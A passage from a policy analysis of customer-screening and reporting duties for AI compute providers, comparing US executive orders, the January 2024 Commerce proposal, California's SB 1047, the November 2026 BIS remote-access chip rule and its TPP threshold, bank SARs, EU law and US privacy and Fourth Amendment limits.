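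Owners of very large clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order covered clusters in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 101,000 H100 chips, at 989 trillion operations a second each. A provider with such a cluster had to disclose the hardware but not the customers who rented it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making both duties permanent, with quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

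#### The proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal came closer to a SAR for compute. It would have required US providers to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report within 15 days any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had the same duties, and US providers would have had to pass on the resellers' reports.

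The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of accelerator. A provider could have taken most of this from its billing records, but it would have had to ask the customer about its cybersecurity and other required details. It would also have had to check every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

The reporting trigger described the danger vaguely. A provider cannot tell from an invoice whether a future model will be good at hacking, so the department planned to set technical criteria for which models the trigger covered. These would probably have been based on size. An American group training a model that met the criteria would not have triggered a report.

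The government does not appear to have finalized this rule. The duty to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110 and lost its legal basis when Trump revoked that order. The identity checks come from the order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, so the government could still finalize that part.

#### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. It used the same 10^20 figure to define a computing cluster. The operator's duties began when a customer rented enough computing power to train a "covered model", which meant one that needed more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

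- identify the customer, its business purpose and its source of payment
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- record the internet addresses it used and the times of access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training and models promptly.

This was closer to keeping records for later investigations than to reporting suspicion. An operator would not have had to decide whether a customer was dangerous, and would have reported only if the Attorney General asked. The maximum fine was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Even the $10 million limit would have been modest for an operator earning $100 million from one customer.

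Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the operators' duties, though a lower threshold would have covered many more ordinary customers. California's next AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, put duties on developers but left out the checks on cloud customers.

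### Checks abroad as a condition of selling chips

Export rules give the US government another way to influence compute providers, because foreign data centres want American chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews applications to sell certain chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, one condition is that the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures must prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Another condition caps total shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity of the same product that the seller ships for use in the United States.

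The KYC condition depends on the buyer's cooperation. A data centre in China has to screen its own customers on behalf of the US government, and American officials may have little chance to check its records. If the data centre breaks its promise, the US government can refuse later licences, but the data centre will already have the first chips.

For a long time, these export rules did not cover renting out chips without shipping them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an official 2009 opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that opinion in 2014.

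The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by extending the bureau's powers to cases in which a foreign person uses a controlled item through the internet or a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it. In November the bureau restricted remote use without waiting for the new power, by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the service.

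### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the seller has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau decides each application separately.

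The parent's location matters because a Chinese group can rent through a subsidiary elsewhere. Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba company in Megaspeed's records, is in Singapore but counts as Chinese under the new rule. Exporters selling chips already had to look at the parent company. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had restated this in May and allowed honest data centre operators to keep using the chips they had.

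The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the limits on chip sales by renting in third countries. The rule mentions weapons and cyber-espionage as possible uses of the resulting models, but it requires a licence whether or not there is any sign of such a use.

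#### Converting the threshold into chips

"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. The unit goes back to the chip rules of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In simplified form:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × length of the numbers in bits

Multiplying by the bit length offsets much of the speed that chips gain from using shorter numbers. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 758 of these chips. An operator could provide 94 servers with eight H100s each without reaching the limit, but not 95. For Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which score about 36,000 each, the limit is about 330.

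**This threshold is far lower than those in the earlier rules.** At 34 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. They could perform 10^23, the old threshold for biological models, in less than five days. Megaspeed's recorded agreement with Apex appears to cover about 18,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, so it would have been almost 24 times the new threshold.

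TPP measures how much the hardware could do, regardless of how much the customer uses it. A customer that leaves half its chips idle needs the same licence as it would if it ran all of them day and night. The threshold is easy to apply because the operator only has to count the chips it has made available, without collecting telemetry or estimating utilisation.

#### Linked data centres

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the total computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. An operator that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 at a linked site in Malaysia has therefore provided about 12.7 million TPP and needs a licence.

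If the customer instead rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies whose sites are not linked, neither company exceeds the limit, and each may be unaware of the other. The rule therefore deals with splitting inside one operator's network but leaves much of the problem of compute structuring unsolved.

It is also unclear whether the computing power of several small customers at one site counts together towards the limit. The bureau's explanation of the rule sometimes refers to computing power for "an entity" and sometimes to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would be below the limit separately but above it together. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding, among other points. The bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

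#### What counts as knowledge

Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very probably true. The government can infer knowledge when a company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids finding out more. Suppose a compute provider's new customer is registered in Singapore, but its directors live in Shenzhen and its deposit comes from a Chinese technology group. If the provider asks no questions, it could hardly claim later that it did not know the customer had a Chinese parent company.

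A bank has to act on weaker evidence than a data centre operator, because it must report a customer it suspects even if it cannot settle the question. An operator that properly investigates a doubtful customer and finds no Chinese parent can probably go ahead without a licence, even if some doubt remains. Its records of these checks could then be its best defence.

The duty continues after the chips have arrived. If a data centre begins by serving Japanese customers and later gives a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster add that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale. The rule also covers controlled American chips built into foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

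#### Existing customers

A data centre operator that was already providing this much computing power to the listed companies has 90 days to get a licence to continue. Counted from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. An operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions".

The threat is strongest against a growing company, because a neocloud that needs new Nvidia chips every year cannot risk losing its supply. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose. Morrison Foerster also call the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The official position since 2009 gave operators some reason to think they were acting lawfully. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

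#### What a data centre has to find out

The rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places. A data centre that wants to apply the rule needs to know:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- who else owns or controls part of the customer
- whether the customer resells computing power, and to whom
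- how many chips the listed companies can use, including at linked sites
- whether any of these facts have changed since the last check.

A Chinese investor's small stake in a customer does not by itself make a licence necessary, because the requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. But the operator may have to examine the stake to find out who controls the company. The operator can count chips from its own billing records, but it often relies on the customer for ownership information, so a customer could evade the rule by using a nominee owner, without changing how many chips it uses or for how long.

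**The rule depends on ownership and capacity, not on dangerous use.** A Chinese carmaker that rents 800 H100s in Thailand to improve its driving software is above the threshold, while a French group that rents 8,000 to develop a cyberweapon is not covered by this part of the rule, even if its telemetry looks suspicious. The rule also appears not to cover chips that a provider rents out inside the United States, because there is no export or foreign transfer. The January 2024 proposal would have required a report on some foreign customers who rent such chips.

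One exemption depends on purpose, since customers need no licence for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests videos or products. A Chinese company could claim to be training a recommender but train a language model instead. Telemetry might help expose this, so classifying workloads could be useful here even though it is not needed for the main threshold.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They can help the government track chips, but they can't replace reports about suspicious training.

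### Reports compared with licences

The January 2024 proposal resembles the banks' system more closely than the rule now in force:

| | Bank's SAR | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Banks and other financial firms | US cloud providers; foreign resellers through them | Chip exporters, data centre owners and operators |
| Trigger | Suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more | Foreign customer training a large model with possible cyber risks | More than 12 million TPP for companies based in listed places |
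| Standard | Reason to suspect is enough | Knowledge | Knowledge, including wilful avoidance of facts |
| What they must do | Report | Report within 15 days | Get a licence |
| Legal protection | Immunity from lawsuits over the report | Protection for acting in good faith, under the emergency-powers law | Lower penalties possible for owning up to a violation |
| Secrecy towards the customer | Strict | No comparable ban | No comparable ban; the customer may have to supply the details |
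| Maximum prison term for wilful violations | Usually 5 years, 10 in serious cases | 20 years | 20 years |
| Feedback | Occasional summaries | Follow-up questions from the government | A decision on each application |

A licence gives the provider a government decision on the individual customer before the work starts, which banks don't get. But the government must handle every application, which limits how many customers a licensing rule can cover, whereas receiving a report takes almost no effort.

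Keeping reports secret from customers would be less useful for compute providers than for banks. A launderer who learns of a report may move the money within minutes, but a developer using 38,000 chips cannot easily move its training run. The provider also usually needs the developer's explanation to understand the records. Stolen accounts and suspected weapons projects are exceptions, so a law could allow secrecy in those cases without requiring it in every case.

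EU law does not appear to contain a comparable duty for compute providers. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations, but the company that rents out the chips does not have to identify its customers or report their training. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting companies must tell the authorities if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This duty probably covers many cloud providers and could apply, for example, if a customer complained that another was planning an attack. But the same law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store. Another EU law requires cloud providers to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually with a first warning within 24 hours, but this covers attacks on their services,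 not the purpose of a customer's model.

### What a provider may tell the government

American privacy law limits voluntary reporting. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network, a description that fits most rented computing. Such a company may not normally give the government a customer's files or records about the customer. Exceptions include consent, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and disclosures needed to protect the provider's own rights or property.

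A provider that found an undeclared training run could therefore face a legal risk if it sent the invoices to the Commerce Department. The emergency exception might cover a customer close to releasing a virus, but is unlikely to cover one whose model might become dangerous next year. The simplest solution is for a provider to require all customers above a certain size to agree in advance that it may report specified facts, such as the number of chips or a false attestation. Customers who refused could switch to another provider, so this works best if all providers require the same agreement.

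The government can also demand records. A subpoena is generally enough for a customer's name, payment details and times of use. For other records that do not reveal content, investigators can get a court order by showing specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation. They generally need a warrant for the customer's files. All of these powers depend on somebody already suspecting the customer, so they help investigations but do not create routine monitoring.

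Congress could add an exception to the privacy rules for dangerous AI activity, as it has for child sexual abuse material. Online services must report that material when they learn of it, but the law does not make them search for it. A regulation based on existing powers would be easier to challenge in court, because an agency cannot override a law passed by Congress, and no court has decided whether the emergency powers behind the January 2024 proposal would have overridden the privacy rules.

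#### Do customers have a constitutional right to privacy?

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, they generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily gave to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* in 1976. That ruling is an important reason the government can require banks to report so much without a warrant.

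In 2018, the court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States*. Police had obtained 127 days of location records from a man's mobile phone companies without a warrant. The majority held that people do not meaningfully choose to share such a detailed account of their movements, since a phone produces it automatically. But the majority called its decision narrow and did not overturn *Miller*.

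Billing records for AI chips look much more like bank records. A company chooses to rent 5,000 accelerators and knows that the provider will count them. Telemetry is closer to the phone records in that machines produce it automatically and in great detail, but it mostly describes how hardware behaves and reveals little about anyone's private life. Courts would therefore probably allow the government to require reports of chip-hours and ownership. They might be more doubtful about continuous readings from a small customer's server, especially if better classifiers could use those readings to infer what the customer was working on.

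Encrypted data raise a stronger objection. A customer that encrypts its files and keeps the key stores them on the provider's machine without letting the provider read them, so it is hard to argue that the customer has voluntarily disclosed the contents. A law that required providers to decrypt and search everyone's code would also make the providers agents of the government, so the Fourth Amendment could apply to their searches as it does to police searches. Providers might be unable to comply with such a law when customers use confidential computing.

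The November 2026 rule depends entirely on metadata, such as chip counts, times and payment details, except in its exemption for recommender systems, so applying the rest of the rule does not require anyone to read customers' files. Metadata is also largely enough to find an undeclared training run of 10^26 operations. But it cannot show whether a small biology model was trained on harmless proteins or dangerous viruses. To find that out, the government would need the customer's consent, a warrant based on other evidence, or a proof from the customer's own hardware that reveals nothing else.
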